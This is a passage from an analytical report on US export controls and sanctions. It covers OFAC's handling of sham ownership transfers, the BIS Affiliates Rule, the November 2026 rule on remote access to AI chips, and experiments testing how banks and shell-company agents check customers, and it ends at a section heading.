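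OFAC has tried to deal with such transfers by looking beyond registered ownership. In guidance from 2014, quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, it accepted that a company is no longer automatically blocked once its sanctioned owner sells down to below 50 percent, but told businesses to make sure the transfer was not "merely a sham transaction". OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) lists warning signs, including a sale to a relative or close associate, a price that no unrelated buyer would have agreed to, a transfer close in time to the sanctions, and a former owner who still helps to run the business. No single sign is decisive, and a sale at market value to an unrelated buyer is evidence that the transfer was real.

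The advisory has no legal force of its own, but OFAC has acted on the same reasoning. Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, one for each of his minor children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped them from moving money through American banks. The US government later sanctioned the company and the foundations. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment through his nephew and failing to comply with a subpoena.

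Davis Polk objects that the advisory erodes the "bright line" between ownership and control. A business that finds a 45 percent stake now also has to judge whether the seller of the other shares really gave them up, which costs money and leaves room for honest mistakes. But a clear threshold also lets owners arrange their holdings to stay below it.

British law goes further and includes a test of who controls a company. Roman Abramovich owned less than half of the steelmaker Evraz, but he and his associates could appoint directors, and the British authorities concluded that he controlled it, according to LexBlog's *Sanctions Compliance Beyond the 50% Rule*.

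One of OFAC's examples is closer to the Nettrix case than anything in the Affiliates Rule. A company sanctioned for drug trafficking reincorporated under another name, with new owners on paper, and carried on its old business. OFAC can treat the new company as blocked if the old owners still have an interest in it. To restrict it, BIS would have to prove a 50 percent stake, show that the new company was buying for the old one, or add the new company to the Entity List.

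### How many companies the rule would add

Kharon says the rule would bring thousands of hidden subsidiaries under the controls, but it has a commercial interest in a large number. China's commerce ministry also spoke of thousands of affected Chinese companies, but it had a political interest in making the rule look sweeping. BIS did not publish a count and estimated only that exporters would submit 245 more licence applications a year.

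These figures are compatible if most sellers would rather drop a customer than apply for a licence that BIS will probably refuse. The number of applications is therefore a poor guide to how much trade the rule would stop.

Research on Russian owners gives some idea of how much an ownership test can expand a list. Nicolazzo and Anastasio found 342 sanctioned people and organisations with links to European companies. In 1,871 of those companies, the sanctioned party's stake exceeded 50 percent at every level of the chain, an average of between five and six companies per sanctioned party. Chinese industrial groups may have more or fewer subsidiaries.

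Any such count depends on the records used. The oil company Rosneft names 22 subsidiaries in its annual report, but Jinhwan Kim of Stanford and his colleagues found 632 by combining several databases, according to Gelfand (2026), in *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs*. They also found that the share of oligarch-linked companies incorporated in tax havens rose from 5 percent in 2009 to 30 percent in 2023. The data provider OpenSanctions applies no percentage threshold because reliable ownership figures are rare in most of the places where they matter, according to its *Down the ownership chain* (2026).

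### The truce and the suspension

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. The new controls covered some products made outside China with small amounts of Chinese material. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period.

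The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule from 10 November 2025, in a Federal Register notice that provided for its automatic return a year later. BIS said it would continue to evaluate the national security interests at stake, and did not say that the rule had been a mistake. In November 2026, days before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. It had still not considered the public comments on the rule, including any on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent.

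China similarly extended its suspension of tighter restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States on 24 November, until 27 January 2027 (International Business Times, *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline*, 2026). These restrictions are separate from the rare earth controls. Both governments have kept their restrictions ready for use, and the American rule will return first unless BIS extends its suspension again.

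Even if the rule returns unchanged, a listed firm that owns 55 percent of a subsidiary will have had 14 months' notice to sell 6 percent of it, taking its stake below 50 percent. Nobody has published evidence that Chinese firms are doing this, but OFAC's experience suggests that officials should be somewhat suspicious of share sales during the suspension.

### Arguments for and against

Matthew Axelrod, who formerly led export enforcement at BIS, told Kharon that it was "easy" for a listed company to set up another subsidiary outside the list's reach. The rule removes that option for subsidiaries the firm openly owns, and it covers new ones from the day they are founded.

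Exporters mainly question whether they can comply with the rule. A free government search tool contains the names on the Entity List, but BIS concedes that under the rule it would no longer be a complete guide to which customers require a licence. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* argues that sellers must trace foreign customers to their ultimate beneficial owners to comply. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) points out that no screening tool has complete ownership data, and asks whether BIS would punish a company whose tool had missed a listed owner.

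BIS replies that exporters should already be doing this work for the Treasury's sanctions. That is true of large companies with sanctions departments, but a small manufacturer with a few Chinese customers may never have bought ownership data. BIS's paperwork estimate also says little about the burden. It allows 29.4 minutes for each application, so 245 applications would take

245 × 29.4 minutes ≈ 120 hours a year

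for the whole country. The figure leaves out the hours that sellers would spend researching owners, including all the customers who turn out to need no licence. A promise not to penalise sellers who had made a documented, reasonable search would answer much of the exporters' complaint without weakening the rule for anyone who knew better.

China's commerce ministry called the rule an abuse of export controls that stretched the idea of national security and disrupted supply chains. The objection is partly valid, because the rule restricts a subsidiary based on its owner, without any finding that the subsidiary did something wrong, and some of the companies it covers must be harmless. These companies can ask BIS for an exclusion, but changing an entry takes a unanimous vote of the interagency committee. China's objection to the method is harder to take seriously, because its own rare earth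 controls of October 2025 also extended to companies at least 50 percent owned by its listed parties.

A lower threshold would help in some cases but add to the burden in many more. In Nicolazzo and Anastasio's data, 819 companies had links between 25 and 50 percent. Lowering the threshold to 25 percent would raise the number of covered companies by 44 percent, from 1,871 to 2,690.

### Which cases the rule would have caught

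Keeping the rule in force after November 2025 would not have affected most of the purchases in these cases, because they had already been made. A more useful question is what would have happened if BIS had adopted the rule before listing Huawei in 2019.

The rule would have worked most clearly against Huawei's affiliates, because Huawei's first listing would probably have covered most of the 152 at once. The rule would also have covered Higon, the chip company that Sugon majority-owned. It would not have covered Nettrix, Sophgo or, after its sale, Honor, since nobody has shown that a listed firm owned at least half of any of them.

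If the Inspur parent company's reported one-third stake is in Inspur Electronic, the 50 percent rule would not have covered the server business during the two years before BIS listed it by name, unless other listed firms owned another 17 percent. A 25 percent threshold would have covered it. Neither version would have applied to Aivres, which is an American company.

The 50 percent rule would not have covered Megaspeed either. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes Alice Huang as its controlling shareholder, which conflicts with the register, but neither account includes a listed firm. The rule would have made the eventual listing simpler, because naming the parent, Swiftdata, would have covered Megaspeed and any foreign company that Megaspeed half owned. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says it will "seek all legal avenues"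 to defend its rights (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*).

The Affiliates Rule works best against purchases through unlisted subsidiaries, such as those SenseTime allegedly made. Without the rule, a supplier or prosecutor had to establish whom the subsidiaries were buying for. The rule would have required a licence for these sales if SenseTime owned at least half of each subsidiary, whatever the subsidiaries planned to do with the goods. It would have made no difference to iFlytek, which rented its chips.

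## The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Neither the Entity List nor an ownership test stopped iFlytek from renting chips, because BIS treated renting out computing power as a service outside the export rules. On 19 November 2026 a new rule brought large rentals to Chinese companies under those rules. Its main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if the shipper knows the data centre will give a Chinese company access to a significant volume of computing power. "Chinese" is shorthand here for any company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

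Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 132-page rule without first inviting comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

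The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described the drafting of the rule in August, before the announcement.

### A control on chips that depends on their use

Section 744.24 still regulates the movement of chips, but whether a licence is needed now depends on who will use them over a network. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the agency's 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

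Whether the control applies to a sale depends on what the exporter knows at the time, and knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. Under the text BIS published, the control covers data centres "wherever located", so a data centre in Norway is covered if it rents enough computing power to a company in Shanghai. Johnson instead describes the control as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

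An operator can also find a Chinese customer long after the chips arrive. BIS covers these later rentals because the export rules count a change in an item's end use as a transfer within a country, even if the item does not move. If an operator in Jakarta buys chips for local banks and then starts supplying a large volume of computing power to a Chinese company, whoever makes that change needs a licence, whether it is the owner, the operator or someone else. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so a covered chip remains under the control when it is built into a foreign server.

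BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial that most listed firms face. The rule therefore doesn't ban large rentals to Chinese companies. BIS could approve one with conditions on who logs in and what they run.

Chips that were already serving Chinese customers on 19 November needed separate treatment, because there was no new shipment or change of use to license. BIS gave their operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but weaker for one that built a data centre for a single Chinese tenant and does not plan to expand it. The public can comment until 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to correct any mistakes before the deadline.

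### Which customers count

The rule applies the 2023 headquarters test to the remote user as well as to the recipient of the chips. INF Tech meets the test because it is in Shanghai, and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex does because its ultimate parent is in China. The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so an operator can't avoid it by renting to a reseller in Dubai that the operator knows is acting for a company in Beijing.

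Whether a customer is on the Entity List makes no difference to this test. iFlytek is on the list and INF Tech is not, but a data centre needs a licence for large rentals to either. A listed firm with its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese parent is not a covered customer. If Megaspeed wanted to rent chips from another provider, whether the rental needed a licence under section 744.24 would depend on the same unresolved question about its headquarters that affected its purchases.

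BIS says data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking whether persons in the covered countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. This is a considerable change for compute providers, which did not have to ask about nationality under the 2009 opinion.

The duty to investigate is wider than the licence requirement. Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 chips, and its only shareholder is a businesswoman who lives in Shanghai. The provider has to find out about her, but her ownership alone may not create a licence requirement, because the headquarters test refers to a parent company. Her ownership should still prompt the provider to ask where the managers work and whether someone in China is the real customer.

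The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already asked some exporters for this kind of information. In January 2026 it eased its licensing policy for sales of certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. Applicants had to show that the recipient would screen remote users, and to list any remote users who were in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or had an ultimate parent there. This supports Tan's argument that BIS could control remote use through licence conditions. But BIS can set such conditions only when a sale needs a licence, and Indosat's purchase in Indonesia did not.

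### What 12 million TPP means in chips

A volume of computing power is "significant" if it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. The corresponding number of chips is

number of chips = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP of each chip

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. This figure already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is then

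12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

or 95 servers with eight chips each. The Blackwell chips in a 72-chip rack do about 2,500 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 40,000 and a threshold of 300 chips. Four racks stay below it and five exceed it. INF Tech rented 32 racks:

2,304 × 40,000 ≈ 92 million TPP

This is nearly eight times the threshold. Other rentals compare as follows, if each server in Brisbane had eight chips:

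| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern University of Science and Technology | 8 A100s | 40,000 | 0.003 |
| Suzhou institute (amount requested) | 4,000 A100s | 20 million | 1.7 |
| Beijing company using servers in Brisbane | About 2,400 H100s | 38 million | 3.2 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 92 million | 7.7 |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

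The threshold separates a university renting one server from a company training large models. It still leaves room for useful work. Chips with a total TPP of 12 million can do about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40 percent of that for 90 days, the total is

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about an eighth of what INF Tech's chips could do in the same time. That is enough to adapt an existing model or train a fairly small one, but far too little to train a frontier model of 2026.

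TPP measures speed, not the amount of computation done, so the length of a rental does not affect whether it exceeds the threshold. A company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, but one that rents 700 for five years does not, even though it gets more than 200 times as much computation. This may not matter much for frontier training, because few developers would spend five years on one model. It matters more for running models, which BIS also wants to restrict, because a company can serve users from the same chips year after year.

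### One customer or all of them?

The published explanations of the rule do not make clear whether a data centre adds up its computing power separately for each Chinese customer or across all of them. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to significant access for "an entity" and in others to significant volumes for "companies". Law firms differ in the same way, with Wiley's alert using "an entity" and Morrison Foerster using "companies".

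Suppose that 20 unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre. Each company has about 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they have 32 million, well above it. The operator needs a licence if BIS counts the customers together, but not if it counts each one separately. If BIS counts them together, a small customer's access can depend on how many other Chinese companies are renting in the same building.

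A combined count would also be more work for providers. They would have to find out where every customer is headquartered, including a university with eight chips, because any customer could take the total over the limit. With separate counts, a provider could concentrate on its largest customers, but a Chinese group could rent through several subsidiaries, each below 12 million.

The choice makes a large difference to the total amount of renting that could continue without licences. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026. With a combined count, they would have to spread those chips over at least

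1,000,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 1,300 separate data centres

to stay below the threshold everywhere. With separate counts, a few large data centres could hold a good part of them. BIS's stated concern is with training and running advanced models, and 20 unrelated companies with 100 chips each can't readily pool them to train one. A sensible compromise would be to count customers together only if they have the same ultimate parent or are acting for each other.

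BIS has made it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a rental between buildings. The threshold applies across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This works well for training, because chips in two buildings can work on the same model only if a fast network connects them. It is less effective for smaller jobs that don't need to exchange data, which a company can run in unconnected data centres under different operators. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for industry comments.

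### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos come next in a social media feed. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, ByteDance could have needed licences for the computers that select videos for TikTok users abroad, and Alibaba for those that suggest products to its foreign shoppers.

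But the exemption means a provider has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. What a customer runs is harder to keep track of than where it is headquartered, because a company can switch a cluster from ranking videos to training a language model in an afternoon. ByteDance and Alibaba do both kinds of work, and providers generally don't monitor what their customers run.

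Without reading the customer's data, a provider may be able to tell whether a system is serving recommendations or training a language model. Demand for recommendations rises and falls with the hours when people use an app, while training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and moves a lot of data between them. These patterns are less useful when a customer says it is training a new recommender, particularly since some recent recommenders have a similar design to language models.

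A provider also has a commercial reason to believe a customer who says a cluster is for recommenders, because that use needs no licence. The exemption would be easier to check if it covered only serving recommendations and required customers to do this on separate machines. This would inconvenience honest companies, which also need to train their recommenders, but they could apply for a licence.

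### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries. The requirement applies whatever the customer's nationality, so a supplier needs a licence even to ship these chips to a Malaysian company with no connection to China.

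Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country requirement if they file the required reports, which Stan says are due monthly. An American cloud company can therefore continue to equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. However, the exemption does not cover section 744.24, so the company needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

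For other buyers in these five countries, BIS no longer has to rely on the seller to notice a front company, because it sees the application and can ask about the owner, the building and the customers before the chips leave. The Megaspeed inquiry, the Singapore fraud case, the alleged Florida shipments and the order with supposed Thai end users each involve Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and none involves Brazil. A buyer can still lie in an application, and a smuggler can choose another country. The five do not include Japan, where Tencent rents 15,000 chips, so the control there depends on what exporters and operators know about their customers.

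BIS also warned governments that tolerate evasion. The consequences could include import restrictions, a lower status in the US export control system, and Entity List designations for the foreign companies and individuals involved.

The rule matters greatly to Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply, and his government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements (the number is from Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). He also asked the US government to clarify how the rule applied to licensing and to services for third parties, as The Star's *Malaysia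 seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports. If a data centre leases space to a cloud company, which then rents to someone else, the data centre needs to know whether it or the cloud company must check the final customer. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for more guidance and support for companies.

By 1 December Johari was complaining that Malaysia could hardly enforce the rule without proper records of who imported the chips. He told parliament that he had asked the US government for a list, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). His complaint is partly fair, since a customs form may list a freight company and include little about the data centre. But Malaysia already has some useful records, as Bloomberg was able to trace Megaspeed's imports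 using Malaysian customs data. BIS will also get the names of future buyers through the new licences, and could share them with the Malaysian authorities where American confidentiality rules allow.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, would accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He would not accept conditions that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. These conditions concern manufacturing, and BIS's summary of the rule does not include them. Anwar's position still suggests that Malaysia will be reluctant to treat a company as a risk merely because it is Chinese, which is what section 744.24 does. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called American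 claims about his country's excess capacity "misguided and wrong", according to a headline in The Straits Times.

### The May 2026 guidance and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Section 744.24 extends the 2023 headquarters test. Exporters had been unsure for a year whether that test was still in force, until BIS confirmed in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that it was. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) explains that the agency's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule applied only to sales that did not involve a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another covered place.

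Some sellers may have shipped chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies in the meantime, believing that they needed no licence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS told bona fide data centre operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. The operators needed this assurance because General Prohibition Ten can make it an offence to use or service unlawfully exported goods. The assurance covers the operators' continuing use of the chips but does not protect the sellers.

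The November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* describes how that rule would have sorted countries into three tiers: close allies exempt from licensing, most other countries with a presumption of approval, and China and similar countries with a presumption of denial. It was also meant to restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad. The Trump administration abandoned the tiers, but Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the administration was imposing many of the same customer checks as conditions of individual licences and agreements with particular countries.

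The repeal also removed a control on exporting the weights of certain AI models, the numbers that a developer obtains through training and needs to run the model. But BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can therefore apply section 744.24 to chips made in Taiwan that never passed through the United States.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

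Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If those deployments already needed licences, providers could face penalties for deals that their lawyers had approved.

BIS could argue that the existing licence requirement applies when chips are exported *for* a Chinese company, even if another company receives them. The headquarters test is usually described as requiring a licence for exports *to* Chinese companies, as in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In the November rule, however, BIS describes the existing requirement as covering chips exported *for* such companies. Indosat, for example, bought its racks only after INF Tech had agreed to rent them, so BIS could say that Aivres had exported them for INF Tech.

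This reading has some appeal when one customer has reserved the whole shipment in advance. It is much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider that buys chips to serve any customer. It also fits badly with BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, which treated remote use as a service. The rule calls section 744.24 a "new control" and lets existing providers continue for 90 days, which would be odd if their business had already been illegal.

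BIS would have a better case against a provider that had done more than rent out chips, for instance by buying them as a Chinese company's agent or giving it control over the hardware. A provider that only rented out chips and relied on the agency's published opinions has a strong defence. BIS could remove much of the uncertainty by saying that it will not pursue ordinary rentals from before 19 November.

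### Data centres in the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

John Moolenaar, who had criticised gaps in the foundry rule a few months earlier, welcomed the new controls. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called them "an important step" and said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to China. But the rule still allows some rentals, because BIS can license large ones and does not restrict small ones.

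Section 744.24 leaves a bigger gap for anyone who wants a complete ban, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad but not to chips that stay in the United States. If an American cloud company buys chips in California and installs them in Texas, no export takes place, even if a Chinese company then rents them all. ByteDance reportedly used Oracle's chips in the United States in this way. The American government can supervise such a rental more easily than one in Malaysia, but the customer gets the same computing power, and BIS would have trouble explaining why only the Malaysian rental needs a licence.

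The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate had not passed when BIS acted, would let BIS regulate chip rental directly instead of having to treat a change of customer as a transfer of the chip. It would also give BIS the authority to require a licence for remote access, which Senator McCormick objects that it lacks. BIS has avoided part of his objection by regulating shipments and changes of use, but a provider could still argue in court that a chip that stays in its rack has not been transferred in any sense Congress intended.

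## How well banks' customer checks detect shell companies

Under the November 2026 rule, data centres are expected to find out who owns and controls their customers. Banks have done this for decades, and researchers have tested how well they do it by posing as would-be customers and writing to thousands of banks, and to firms that sell shell companies.

### What a bank has to do

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering, which governments write into national law. Banks are supposed to take a "risk-based approach", which means checking riskier customers more closely.

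*Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), a rule from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), requires banks to verify who their customers are, identify the beneficial owners of companies, understand what each account is for, and monitor transactions so that they can report suspicious ones. Before this rule, American banks did not have to know who owned a corporate customer.

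According to FinCEN guidance (2018), a bank needs the names of everyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company and of one person with managerial control. If five partners own 20 percent each, the bank needs only the manager's name. NCUA's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers* explains that the bank may rely on what the customer says about its owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. Exporters can rely on their customers' statements in much the same way under BIS's guidance. Checking a passport shows that the named owner exists, but not that he or she owns the company.

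In February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. Banks now check once and update the information when risk or new facts warrant it, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Mintz's *FinCEN Eases Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements* (2026) reports that the banking industry had wanted this change since 2016. The change reduces paperwork, but a single check soon goes out of date for a company like Megaspeed, which changed hands twice in 2023.

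### Emails to the sellers of shell companies

The best-known test, reported in *Global Shell Games*, looked at company-formation agents, which set up companies for clients. Around 2010 and 2011, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company, lower taxes and confidentiality, and asked which identity documents the firm would require.

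The researchers varied the messages at random. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In another, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the FATF rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

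Nearly half of the replies (48 percent) did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. These are shares of the replies, and most American firms never answered. As a share of all emails, offers of a company without any identification came to 8.4 percent in the international sample and 9.2 percent in a separate American one. A buyer would therefore have had to approach

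1 ÷ 0.084 ≈ 12 firms

on average in the international sample to get such an offer, or about 11 in the United States.

The answers to the main versions in the international sample were as follows, in percent of emails sent:

| Message | Certified ID required | Weaker ID required | No ID required | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 18.9 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 15.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
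| Terrorism risk | 15.3 | 11.1 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 16.9 | 16.4 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Mentions penalties | 15.9 | 19.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offers extra money | 14.2 | 17.6 | 6.0 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

Firms replied less often to the apparent terrorist and made fewer offers of an untraceable company, so some did notice the risk. They made such offers to the apparently corrupt official as often as to the consultant from Denmark. Telling firms about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance of it was probably not the main problem.

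Findley and colleagues conclude that firms were less likely to demand certified documents from the customer who posed a corruption risk than from the low-risk customer. But this difference arises almost entirely because fewer firms replied to the riskier customer. Among firms that answered, 33 percent demanded certified documents from the riskier customer and 34 percent from the low-risk one. These firms treated the two customers about the same, although a risk-based approach calls for stricter checks on the riskier one. The evidence that money buys secrecy is also weaker than the report's summary suggests. When the customer offered to pay extra, firms demanded certified documents less often, but they also offered to skip identification altogether less often, though the second drop could be chance.

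Company formation agents in tax havens did best at checking customers' identities. A buyer would have had to approach about 25 of them to get an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Agents in Malaysia, Hong Kong, Singapore and the British Virgin Islands all did better than American ones. Only 10 of the 1,722 agents in the American sample asked for certified documents. A seller that treats a customer in Singapore or the British Virgin Islands as suspicious and one in Tampa as safe may therefore be wrong about which is riskier. Agents had near-perfect records in some countries that license and supervise them, so the rules can work when a government enforces them.

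The researchers did not buy any companies, so some firms might have asked for a passport before completing a sale. Firms that never replied may also have been refusing without saying so. To test this, the researchers sent these firms a harmless question, and more than 90 percent ignored that too. Most of the non-replies were therefore not a response to risk, although the lower reply rate for the apparent terrorist shows that some were.

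### A second round, and a test of banks

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 approaches. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers requiring no identification rose slightly, from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, while demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds used different pools of firms, and the authors are cautious about the comparison. But a decade of new rules should have produced a visible improvement, and they found none.

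Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) tested banks by setting up 12 real companies in places that included New Zealand, the Seychelles, Bangladesh and Pakistan. They then emailed about 5,000 banks three times each to ask for an account. The emails were truthful but didn't mention the study. *Behavioral Institutionalism*, their conference draft, reports that 22.7 percent of the 15,563 emails got an answer.

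Banks more often refused customers who posed a terrorism risk or insisted on secrecy. But they followed the same routine for every customer they were willing to consider, and did not ask the risky ones more questions. The draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive to risk", while the abstract that Findley and colleagues published with their data describes them as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. The published article should carry more weight than the draft, but both versions contradict the idea that banks fit their checks closely to the customer.

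Banks' responses also did not differ significantly between companies that reported revenues of $500,000, $3 million and $30 million. If greed were the main reason for weak checks, banks should have been keener to accept the companies with the highest revenue. In their summary of the published article *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest that banks were following habits and standard procedures.

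In about a third of their requests for identity documents, the banks did not specify that the documents had to belong to the company's real owner, so a passport from the company's representative might have been enough. Many shell companies have a nominee director, a professional stand-in who may serve hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them. A bank can check this person thoroughly and still not find out who owns the company.

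The experiment tested only the first exchange of emails, so it could not show whether banks would have noticed something later, when money began to move. It also could not show whether banks would catch a lie from a well-known customer, such as Meng Wanzhou's false statement to HSBC about Skycom, which more identity documents would not have exposed.

### Registers of owners

A government register of company owners could save banks and exporters from each having to investigate the same company. Britain and the European Union promoted public registers of beneficial owners in the 2010s. These had accuracy problems from the start, because owners declared themselves without having to prove anything. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found entries in the British register for a "Mr Jesus Christ", resident in "Heaven", and a "Mr XXXXXX". False entries with ordinary names and real addresses do more harm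 than these obvious ones, because a bank may accept them.

Britain began requiring proof of identity from new directors and owners in November 2025. This should remove invented people from the company register, but the true owner can still register shares in the name of a real cousin or employee.

Public access to registers of company owners has also shrunk. In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the rule that opened member states' registers to everyone, because it interfered too seriously with owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Several countries then closed their registers to the public. EU legislation passed in 2024 gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. The privacy concern is reasonable, since a public register also exposes owners who have done nothing wrong, but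 a server maker that wants to check a European customer may now have to explain why it needs the information.

The United States passed a law in 2021 to create a national register of company owners, the Corporate Transparency Act, but has since abandoned most of it. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all domestic companies. In August 2026 the Treasury announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete what American owners had already reported (U.S. Treasury, 2026, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would relieve small businesses "without compromising our national security". About 28,000 foreign companies still have to report, out of the 32.5 million companies the law originally covered, and FinCEN expects to delete some 15 million reports by February 2027 (Randall, 2026, *FinCEN rule "essentially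 dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*). These foreign companies need to report only their foreign owners.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. They argue that an agency can't repeal an act of Congress by exempting more than 99.9 percent of the companies it covers, and that the law requires FinCEN to keep each report for at least five years after the company ceases to exist. The exemption stands while the case continues, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting data, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

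Even before American companies were excused from reporting, Nvidia could not have looked up a customer in this register, because Congress opened it mainly to law enforcement, regulators and banks. The change matters more to investigators. The original law exempted larger operating companies, so Aivres might never have had to report. But a new company such as RiCloud, incorporated in California in 2025, probably would have had to name the people behind it. Because it is an American company, it now doesn't have to, even though its parent is in Shenzhen.

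### What the system stops and what it costs

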